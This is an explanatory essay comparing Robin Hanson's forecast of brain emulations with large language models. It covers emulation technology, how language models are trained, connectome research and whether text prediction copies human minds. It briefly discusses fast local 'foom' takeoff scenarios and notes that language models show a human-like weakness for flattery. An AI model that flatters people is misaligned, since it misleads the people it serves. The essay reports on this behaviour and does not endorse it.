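# Large language models as human-imitating minds, and the forecast that brain emulations would come first

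## What did the emulation-first picture claim?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, build a working model from the scan, and run it. A good enough model would respond to any input as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls such an emulation an "em".

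For several decades, a small group of economists, computer scientists and futurists thought that brain emulations, or ems, might be the first machines able to replace most human workers. Robin Hanson developed this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016). In his scenario, an employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times, and ems would displace humans from most jobs, perhaps within a century. The emulation-first picture consists of this forecast and Hanson's account of the society that would follow.

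Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further to act as assistants or agents, came first instead. Nobody scanned a brain to make them, but most of the text they learn from came from people, and they converse, argue and take on characters in ways that people recognise. Hanson may therefore have been wrong about scanning but partly right to expect a world of humanlike minds derived from humans. To judge that, we need to know what the emulation-first picture claimed and how much of it depended on scanning.

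### Copying a brain without a theory of thought

Hanson usually explains brain emulation by comparing it to moving a program from an obsolete computer to a new one. A programmer could study the program, guess how it works and write a replacement. Or they could use an emulator, software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the program runs unchanged and nobody has to understand it. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson proposes the second method for the brain.

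Brain emulation needs three technologies. The first is cheap, fast, parallel computers. The second is a scanner that can record a particular brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, including where each type of cell is and what it connects to. The third is a set of models, one for each kind of brain cell, of how that cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. With all three, engineers could build a model with the same input-output behaviour as the original brain. They could attach eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, and then talk to it. Hanson remarks that they would have to convince the emulation that it was an emulation, since its last memory would be of being the human about to enter the scanner.

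In the emulation-first picture, neuroscientists would have to understand cells, and the scan would supply everything else needed for an emulation. They would not need a theory of how brains produce thought.

None of the three technologies was ready when Hanson spoke. He estimated that the wait would be roughly a century even in bad cases, depending on how deep into the brain's structure the models would have to go. Greater depth requires more modelling and more computing for every simulated second. Anders Sandberg, who has studied the engineering problem in detail, gave 2064 as his median year for whole brain emulation, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can match people at most or all mental tasks.) Hanson's view was in the minority, according to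 the same explainer, as researchers tended to think that the first AGI would come by some other path.

### What Hanson assumed

*The Age of Em* is a conditional forecast. Hanson supposes that ems exist and are cheap, then uses textbook economics and other standard social science to work out how they would live. He sets aside whether an em would be conscious, and whether an em of a person would *be* that person, arguing that others had debated those questions for decades while neglecting the practical ones. In a hostile review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind".

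Hanson's forecast depends largely on several simplifying assumptions. He treats an em as a black box. Its owner can switch it on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it faster or slower, but nobody can combine one person's musical skill with another person's memories, or merge two copies once their experiences have diverged. He also assumes strong competition, many buyers and sellers, little regulation, and a world where "no one's in charge". He describes what would happen if people did little to prevent it, but does not recommend that outcome.

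Cheap copying is what makes the em world so strange. Hanson gives the example of a plumber em who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years. Each morning the em splits into a thousand copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, even though its copies have spent more than 99 percent of their combined time working. Employers would also choose whom to copy, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from the few hundred most productive humans. Factories could make the hardware for new workers as fast as they make anything else, so he thinks the economy could double every month instead of about every fifteen years, as it does now.

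In Hanson's account, ems stay recognisably human because they are copied from human brains and engineers cannot freely edit them. Their psychology falls within the ordinary human range, towards the industrious end. They form teams, go stale in their careers after perhaps a century of experience, and need rest, although their short-lived copies can skip it. If engineers could rearrange an em's mind at will, the same competition that selects hard-working people would reward changes that no human brain has ever contained, and each change would weaken the argument from human psychology to em behaviour. Hanson limits his account to an early era partly for this reason.

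### Why ems were supposed to come first

Hanson had been an AI researcher, and his case against ordinary AI arriving early began with an informal survey. He asked people with at least twenty years in some branch of the field how far it had advanced towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, so ems, which he expected in about a century, would arrive much sooner. This estimate assumes that progress is roughly linear and that experts can tell how far off the goal is, and both assumptions now look poor. Hanson also doubted that someone would discover a grand theory of intelligence that made everything easier.

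Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher concerned with the dangers of machines smarter than people, thought something close to that was likely. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated it in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where both then wrote. Yudkowsky expected hand-designed AI to arrive before ems. He thought a small team would understand intelligence well enough to write an intelligent program, which would then improve its own design so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Such a fast, local jump became known as "foom". Hanson expected ems first, and he expected the gains from any kind of machine intelligence to spread through a competitive economy. In predicting which would come first, both men were choosing between copying a brain and designing a mind, and neither man's leading candidate was a network that learns from human writing.

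A more general argument underlay Hanson's timing estimates. He set it out when he bet Joshua Fox, a blog reader, on which kind of AGI would dominate first. Hanson wrote that bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have all accumulated a huge amount of detail that fits them to their surroundings. The more of this detail a system has, the less sense it makes to redesign it from scratch, and the more there is to gain from moving it into a new framework. The human mind is among the most intricately adapted systems known, and the world economy has adapted to human minds. A new kind of mind that could inherit most of that detail would therefore have a strong advantage over one whose makers had to reinvent it.

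This argument favours inheritance over invention without mentioning neurons, and a brain scan is only one way to inherit. The bet was narrower. To settle it, the two men would place the winning technology on a spectrum from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain to "general algorithms of the sort that typically appear in AI journals". A language model lies near the second end, since its design and training method came from AI papers and no part of it copies the wiring of anyone's brain. The agreed test was whether machines would come to control more computing power than human brains do. If machines of this kind pass it, Hanson owes Fox the value of $3,000 invested in an index fund. He could lose the bet even if the reasoning behind his side turned out to be largely sound.

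### How Hanson's odds moved

Hanson has made numerical estimates about the emulation-first picture several times, and they do not all measure the same thing. In his 2016 book, he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5 percent without assuming that they did.

Some time after publication, Hanson raised the unconditional figure to 80 percent and offered to bet on it at even odds. He was predicting that, within some number of economic doublings after an em becomes as cheap as a median human worker, there would be a period when ems earned more than some share of world income and the book described their world well. He left the number of doublings and the share open, but suggested that even a 10 percent share would keep the scenario relevant. This forecast could come true even if ordinary software took over most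 human jobs first, so the 80 percent figure does not measure his confidence that ems would come first.

Hanson reasoned from the survival of old technology. People still walk although they have cars and trains, because trips vary and no vehicle is best for all of them. Mental work varies even more, and Hanson thought that brains integrate knowledge in a way that modular, fast-ageing software would take very long to equal. Once ems ran brain software on the same fast hardware as other programs, he thought they should win back many tasks from conventional software and keep them for a long time. The main threat to this reasoning was that a single team might invent one system that did nearly everything better than all others, a scenario Hanson called "pretty crazy". He did not discuss a general-purpose system that many rival companies build at about the same time by similar methods.

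Hanson gave his plainest ranking of ems against language models later, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a magazine's collection of short answers from AI commentators. He guessed that emulation-based AI was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. The piece is undated, but he cites the writing generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as demonstrations then in the news, which places it in the early 2020s. His median date for human-level AI of any kind was about 2150, and he was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years. He pointed out that impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and that one of them had drawn him into the field in 1983. The ranking depends on this long timeline, because someone who expects language models to stall as earlier methods did, and who allows neuroscience more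 than a century, can easily rank ems slightly ahead.

Hanson also thought that ems would be "far more human-like", and that their world, though strange, would contain much more of what most people count as human value. So at that point he did not regard language models as a substitute for the humanlike minds in his book.

Hanson made another bet, with the researcher Matthew Barnett, on whether ems would precede AGI built from scratch. Barnett posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In about September 2024, the community estimate of Hanson's chance of winning was 3 percent, based on 71 participants.

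Hanson has continued to discuss the comparison. A 2024 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* has a segment on the similarities and differences between ems and language models, followed by one that likens human brains to legacy software, the old code that organisations keep running because it is too hard to replace. In 2025 he gave an interview on language models to the series *Closer To Truth*, titled *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*. He has also recently argued, in Info-Tech's podcast *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, that people should think of AI as their descendants, a view that does not depend on brain scanning. On September 25, 2026, he published a post titled "Don't Other AIs" on *Overcoming Bias*. Because a child is not a copy of its parents, one can call language models humanity's descendants without holding that they work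 as brains do.

### How developers make a language model

The work starts with an enormous body of text: web pages, books, articles, forum posts and computer code, most of which people wrote. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. During training the true next token is already known, so a program can score the guess. The usual score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer:

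loss = −log *p*(true next token)

If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so the loss is highest when the network is confidently wrong. The program then calculates which way to nudge each of the network's adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, so that the loss would have been a little lower. It makes all the nudges and moves on to more text. After trillions of tokens the network predicts well, which has required it to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about how people react to one another, without engineers writing any of this in.

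This stage is called pretraining, and a network that has only been pretrained is called a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, whether that is a legal brief or a quarrel between teenagers. It is trained by imitation learning, which means learning to match what a demonstrator does, regardless of the result. If people commonly make a certain mistake in a certain kind of text, the network achieves the lowest loss by predicting that mistake.

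In post-training, which is everything after pretraining, developers usually begin with example conversations in which an assistant answers well. They train the network to predict those answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. This is still imitation, but with a narrower choice of whom to imitate. Next, they collect preferences by having people or other models pick the better of two answers to the same request. In a common version, a second network learns to predict these choices, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network rates highly.

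That step already uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Reinforcement learning plays a larger part when developers can check results automatically. For example, the model might attempt a programming task eight times, and a program runs each attempt against a set of tests. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0. If two pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. In a simple version of the method, training raises the probability of each step in the two successful attempts in proportion to 0.75, and lowers the probability of each step in the other six in proportion to 0.25. A reward based on this kind of check, such as a passed software test or a correct final answer, is called a verifiable reward. It does not depend on whether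 a person would have reached the solution in the same way.

Pretraining fits language models to a record of human behaviour, and reinforcement learning fits them to results. A brain emulation is derived only from a human, and more directly than a language model is, because the scan captures the machinery that produces one person's behaviour, while pretraining uses only what millions of people wrote down.

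### Six claims

A faithful emulation of a person's brain would necessarily be human-derived and humanlike, able to do that person's job, and attached to what that person cares about, even if its makers didn't know why. Language models could have some of these properties without the others, so the parts of the emulation-first picture need to be examined separately.

1. **Advanced minds derive from humans.** Hanson's argument about adapted systems predicts that inheriting the human mind's accumulated detail will beat reinventing it. Ems inherit by scan. Whether fitting a network to text counts as inheritance of the same sort, or only as a record of its outward effects, is open to dispute.

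2. **Engineers build them without understanding them.** Emulation was attractive because it needed models of cells and no theory of thought. Yudkowsky's hand-designed AI needed deep insight.

3. **They think and behave like people.** An em matches its original in outward behaviour because it has the same internal organisation. A language model might match the behaviour and have quite different workings underneath, so the claim needs separate tests of conduct and of mechanism.

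4. **They can replace workers across the board.** An em can do whatever its original could do at a desk or through a robot body, including the parts of a job that nobody ever wrote down. That is why Hanson expected ems to displace nearly all human workers over a short period, while other software advanced task by task.

5. **They carry human values.** Ems start with the attachments, scruples and vices of the people in the scanner, though competition then selects among those people, and the publisher's summary of Hanson's book warns that ems "reject many of the values we hold dear". Even for ems, then, the claim was never that the values of the present would survive intact.

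6. **They arrive in a world of many competing parties.** This is the only one of the six that a scan does nothing to secure. Hanson assumed it in order to use supply and demand, and defended it against Yudkowsky on the ground that innovations in computing had seldom been large enough to put one team far ahead of everyone else. His conclusions about wages depend on it, since it is competition among owners of copyable workers that would drive an em's pay down to the cost of keeping it running.

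## Can a mind be built before anyone understands it?

Brain emulation and deep learning, the method behind language models, both assume that engineers can produce a capable mind without a theory of how intelligence works. Engineers would make an emulation by copying a brain that already works, and they make a language model by running a procedure that searches for a network that works. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected that people would understand intelligence before they built such a mind.

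### What the builders of an em would need to know

In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), the technology writer Timothy Lee objected to Hanson's comparison of brain emulation to running old software on a new computer. Lee argued that an emulator only works because people designed the old computer. Programmers can learn from its specification which details matter, such as whether a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and ignore the rest, such as the exact voltage. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so anyone modelling a nerve cell has to guess which details matter. Lee expected small errors to build up, as they do in long-range weather forecasts, until the model went wrong.

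Hanson replied in a blog post, *Signal Mappers Decouple*, that brains, unlike the weather, process signals. A device that turns certain inputs into certain outputs must isolate its signals from almost everything else happening in its material, or heat and knocks would garble them. He concluded that natural selection had to produce brain cells whose signalling depends on few of their physical details. As evidence, he pointed out that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with the brain's chemical messengers, and that some 200,000 people heard through artificial ears that reproduced the biology only roughly. An em that worked as well as a person on mild drugs would be good enough for his purposes.

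Those examples show that a working brain tolerates some disturbance, but not how large an error in a cell model it would tolerate, or whether the em could keep learning for years with that error in place. Lee answered that knowing the parts of a system does not always let anyone compute the whole, citing protein folding as an example. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a network trained on known protein structures, predicted most folded shapes accurately without simulating the physics, so training achieved this before a model of the parts did.

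Hanson's plan had always required understanding cells. "'Explain' isn't all or nothing," he told the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named the assumption at the centre of this dispute "scale separation" in their roadmap for the field, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Emulation is feasible only if the brain has some level of detail below which a modeller can stop. A computer has such a level, since one can follow its logic operations and ignore the electric currents underneath, but a turbulent fluid does not, since small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that the project would fail if someone proved that the brain had no such level.

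*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* sets out eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled, from broad functional modules (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). More detailed models need more computing but less understanding of how the brain works. In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, experts favoured levels 4 to 6, which would require scans fine enough to resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The table gives the roadmap's estimates for emulating a human brain in real time at these levels, with level 10 for comparison. The year is the earliest in which $1 million would buy enough processing power, and the range reflects faster and slower trends in the price of computing.

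| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Connections between neurons, and when each neuron fires | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
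| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

Emulating a brain at level 6 takes ten million times as much processing as at level 4. Sandberg and Bostrom also conceded that emulation needs some functional understanding, because researchers must recognise which data matter and be able to test the result.

### Weights that nobody designed

Deep learning avoids a theory of thought by a different method. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. They start out random. Training then repeats one rule:

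new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

A toy network with a single weight, *w*, predicts *w* times its input. The training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, and the loss is the squared error. If *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 1.8 and the loss drops to about 5.8. After another step, *w* is 2.28 and the loss is about 2.1. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, a value that no programmer entered. In a language model, software works backwards from the loss through each layer to compute the gradient for every weight, then updates all the weights at once by the same rule.

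Engineers choose the network's layout, the data, the loss function and the step size, and training then sets the weights. Engineers cannot tell what a weight does by looking at it, although interpretability researchers have traced some of the mechanisms inside trained models.

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro compare this process to evolution. Random starting weights supply variation, text is the environment, and prediction error acts as selection. The comparison is loose in one respect, because mutations are random, whereas the program calculates each training step to reduce the error. But no one in either process knows what the finished product will look like inside.

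The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such cases "competence without comprehension". A spider spins a regular web without knowing geometry, and natural selection, the process that shaped the spider, involves no understanding. The phrase can mean that the builders may not understand the system they made, or that the system may not understand its subject. A pocket calculator does sums without understanding arithmetic, although its designers understand every circuit. By contrast, a brain emulation of a tax lawyer should know what a deduction is as well as the lawyer does, although nobody could explain how its thoughts arose.

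Developers do not fully understand language models. Whether the models understand anything is a separate question, and how developers built them cannot settle it. Evolution is a process without understanding, yet it produced people, who understand a good deal. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro place the models on the lowest rung of Dennett's ladder of minds, with creatures whose behaviour evolution has fixed in advance. They doubt that newer "reasoning" models have reached the rung where a creature tries out actions in imagination, but the studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024.

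### Insight against scale

Yudkowsky based his case for insight partly on human evolution. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, and evolution had little time to produce the difference, yet only humans developed science and industry. He inferred that a few design improvements might separate a feeble mind from a powerful one, and that a programmer who understood them could write them in code. Hanson argued instead that a powerful mind depends on a large accumulation of detail.

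The success of scaling, which means training similar networks with more data and computing power, is strong evidence against the claim that builders need a theory of intelligence. Developers obtained systems that write, program and prove theorems by training networks to reduce their prediction error and then rewarding good results. The developers' insights were mostly about training, such as how to lay out a network so that it learns efficiently or how to keep the learning stable, and none of them amounts to an account of what thinking is.

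Scaling gives much weaker evidence about whether a better method exists. Results from 2020 showed that transformers, the network design behind current language models, improve with added computing along a different curve from an older design, the LSTM. So design affects how much ability a model gains from a given amount of computing, and nobody has shown that transformers are near the limit. Human learning suggests that they are not. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say a person would need 2,855 years to read the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They got the figure by asking ChatGPT, so it is rough, but children learn to talk in less than a hundredth of that time.

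In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that language models lack it. He describes the human cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and repeats across about 100 million similar units. The plan for the whole brain fits in a small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that plan. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do. Byrnes reasons that none is both correct and complete, because a programmer could turn such a theory into a simulation able to do what the cortex does, and nobody has. He guesses that a machine using the simple core could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, and he expects a sudden, local takeoff to follow.

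The cortex proves that some physical process can learn very well on little power. The genome argument adds less than it seems to, because the code for training a language model is also short. Both are compact recipes that produce intricate results, and they differ in how much experience and computing they use. The cortex also does not show that insight is the way to find such a recipe, since evolution produced it without any. Byrnes also holds that language models will never scale to superintelligence, though he says he will not argue for this in that post. A better method could exist even if language models reached superintelligence first.

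Critics ask why, if the method is simple, nobody has found it. Byrnes answered by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unresolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He noted that its proof might turn out to be elegant in hindsight. AI helped produce a proof in November 2026. This doesn't undermine his point that valuable ideas can stay hidden for a long time, but it makes it harder to accept his guess that language models will contribute to the search for a new method only in the way that code libraries and search engines have.

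### Copying the parts and matching the behaviour

Emulation and deep learning both do without a theory of thought, but they give different grounds for trusting the result. Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions make the difference exact. They describe a system by two rules:

next state = *f*(input, current state)

output = *g*(current state)

A second system *simulates* the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first only if it also follows the first system's rule for moving between states, *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. People who build emulations copy *f* and expect the outputs to match as a result. Training compares only outputs, so the trained system may follow a different rule.

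*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) classifies a language model trained on one person's diary as a simulation in this sense. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because the diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

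Even a model that includes a map of real neurons can move like an animal without working like one, if researchers train the rest of the system on behaviour. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a legless nematode worm to a simulated fruit fly body. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a fly but was biologically meaningless, so viewers cannot tell from a video of realistic walking whether a model works as the animal does. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* notes that the preprint appeared two weeks after Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and showed it moving a virtual body.

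In 2024 Mason McGill, a researcher at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect moving objects in videos. They compared the activity of its artificial neurons with recordings from individual neurons in living flies, and the patterns matched. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that the team has since linked the fly's nerve cord to a digital body with 96 leg muscles. When the researchers prompted the model to turn, the neurons running down from its brain became active in a pattern like that of real flies.

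The builders of a brain emulation could compare each cell model with living cells and the wiring with the scan, which would give them some reason to expect the right behaviour in situations they had never tried. This depends on their choosing the right level of detail. If they left out a molecule that matters, every check on the remaining parts could succeed and the emulation could still behave wrongly. Developers of a language model have no original to compare its parts with. They can test the model on a million prompts, but many settings of the weights would give the same answers to those prompts and different answers to others.

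### Brain emulation in 2026

Researchers have mapped the wiring of very small brains but still cannot reliably predict from it what those brains will do. The nematode worm has about 300 neurons. Its first wiring diagram, or connectome, dates from 1986, and researchers now have about ten. Models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours, but Jain and Lichtman (2026) write in *From Pixels to Minds* that the hoped-for synthesis of its genes, wiring and behaviour "has been elusive". In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons summarises the sceptics' complaint as "still no convincing digital worm".

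The fruit fly is the largest success. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, after 33 person-years of manual correction. In September 2026 a group led from Janelia published a connectome of a male's whole central nervous system, which includes the nerve cord and has about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). Hobbyists soon had versions of it playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game, had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

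Mineault also notes that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each connection, or the electrical properties of the cells. In a well-known simulation of the female fly brain published in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron identical properties and multiplied all the connection counts by one constant, which they found by trial and error. Even this crude model correctly predicted parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming. This supports Hanson's view that brains tolerate rough modelling, although a fly's wiring determines much more of its behaviour than a mammal's does.

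Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the real figure would probably be higher because human neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. The images would take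 up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles, but data has turned out to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Engineers have run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on clusters of graphics chips, but they lacked the measurements to make those simulations resemble a real person's brain. The best single-cell recordings capture about 80 percent of the brain at once in larval zebrafish and 50 percent of the neurons in the worm, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to catch every signal. In mammals, physical limits may rule out such recordings for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer what each cell does from its shape, wiring and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They estimate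 that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

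## Does learning to predict human text amount to copying human minds?

Some researchers see pretraining as an indirect way of copying human minds, since people wrote most of the text. Others think a network can predict what people write without resembling them. Much of the dispute depends on what the training objective favours, a question with an exact mathematical answer.

### The best possible predictor

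The pretraining loss, averaged over all the ways in which people continue a passage, is called the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ *p*(x) log *q*(x)

Here *p*(x) is the share of writers who continue with token x, *q*(x) is the probability the network gives to x, and the sum runs over all possible tokens.

Suppose that 80 percent of the people who write "I take my tea with" continue with "milk" and 20 percent with "lemon". If the network gives "milk" a probability of *q*, its average loss is

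L = −0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.8/*q* = 0.2/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.8. The table gives the loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms.

| Probability given to "milk" | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1.34 |
| 1 | infinite |

The same result holds for any number of tokens, because the cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

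L = H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*)

H, the entropy, measures how much the writers vary, and no predictor can reduce it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true shares. D is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the true distribution of continuations, but its average loss in the tea example is still 0.72 bits.

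Such a predictor describes a population of writers and may not match any one of them. Even if every tea drinker in the example always made the same choice, text sampled from the network would have "milk" in four cases out of five. But the network can also use the earlier part of the document. If clues there always separated the lemon drinkers from the milk drinkers, a predictor that used them would cut its loss from 0.72 bits to zero. So a network can lower its loss by inferring what sort of person wrote the text.

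### Text as an indirect brain scan

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes writing as a chain of causes. A person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces words that carry it out. The probability of a piece of text is then a sum over all the states of mind that might lie behind it:

*p*(text) = Σ *p*(text | intention) × *p*(intention | beliefs, desires) × *p*(beliefs, desires)

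The last factor is how common each combination of beliefs and desires is among writers. In pretraining, the network receives only text, with no direct evidence of the writer's state of mind. But a network that represents those states can infer them from the start of a document and use them to predict the rest. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins with the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a predictor needs some model of what else a person with that belief would believe.

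Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its unnamed author believed. After training, a simple linear test on the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89 percent of the time. The network had learned to represent coherent authors even though the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent.

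Experiments with real text gave similar evidence. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit inside it tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. They could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value. In another experiment, researchers asked language models about urban legends and other subjects that people on the internet usually get wrong. About 38 percent of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58 percent when the researchers introduced the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith" and included truthful examples on unrelated subjects. It fell below 20 percent after a preface full of conspiracy theories. Changing the imagined author changed the answers without changing the model's weights. Andreas cautioned that the models of 2022 represented only limited aspects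 of belief and intention, and that none of this made them humanlike in general.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and deep learning, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that training on the internet distils human minds. In distillation, engineers train a second network on the inputs and outputs of a first, which partly copies the first even if they cannot see its weights. Cannell says his view correctly predicted that language models would share people's biases and limitations, including a weakness for flattery and trouble multiplying numbers.

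Cannell's comparison to distillation holds only in part. In ordinary distillation, engineers can give the original network any input they like and often see all its output probabilities. A human writer supplies one finished text, usually without the sights, memories and conversations that led to it. Mistakes that language models share with humans are also weak evidence that the two work the same way, because some tasks are hard for almost any system. For example, any system that must multiply two long numbers in a few steps, without being able to write down intermediate results, is likely to get the answer wrong.

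Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley, compares training to brain scanning for a more sceptical purpose. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) suggests that people learned from the world and wrote down some of the results, and that language models may have acquired their abilities by copying what human minds do. Pretraining would then be a very indirect brain scan that yields a crude copy. This is an alternative to concluding that a simple training method resembles how brains learn because it produces mindlike abilities. That conclusion would rest on the same reasoning that leads scientists to trust a simple theory that predicts well, such as Hooke's law for springs.

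If Levine is right, a language model could inherit much of what people have worked out without inheriting their ability to learn from experience. Hanson's argument about adapted systems favours minds that inherit accumulated human detail, and a language model would inherit only part of that detail. A brain emulation would inherit more, because the scan would include the brain mechanisms that let the person learn.

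### The network and its characters

A brain scan copies one person, but a pretrained network can continue text by almost anyone. In Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how all matter behaves, including people, but they don't have people's goals. Similarly, the network can continue a story whose characters have opposed aims. janus calls the network a "simulator" and the characters "simulacra". A character's wrong answer to an exam question is weak evidence about the best the network can do, because a different opening might have produced a character who got it right.

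janus had assumed that rich simulations of people would come only after superintelligence, unless brain uploading arrived first. GPT-3 changed this view. It suggested that the traces people leave in text might be enough to reconstruct something that functions at a human level. Such a simulation leaves a great deal open. A page or two of text says little about its writer, and the network supplies further details only as the story needs them.

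In *Role play with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing fairly chooses an object at the start and answers every question about it. A chatbot can say it has thought of an object when the network has not settled on one. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the chatbot as playing a role, or more exactly, as keeping many possible characters open and narrowing the range as the conversation proceeds.

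An em in the same game would choose an object, because the person it copied would. A chatbot that writes private notes before replying could record its choice in them, so the example applies most clearly to a model that only predicts the next token of the conversation. Andreas had similarly observed that a base model does not start with any particular set of beliefs, and that the imagined author's beliefs become more definite with each token.

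janus saw no evidence that a pretrained network contains an actor with its own aims behind the characters, though the phrase "role play" might suggest one. During pretraining, the network's output never affects what happens next, so nothing trains it to produce text for its effects. This argument covers only base models. Reinforcement learning does reward a model for the results of its output, and according to the persona selection model, post-training also favours one character, the Assistant, over the others.

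### Predicting a person and being one

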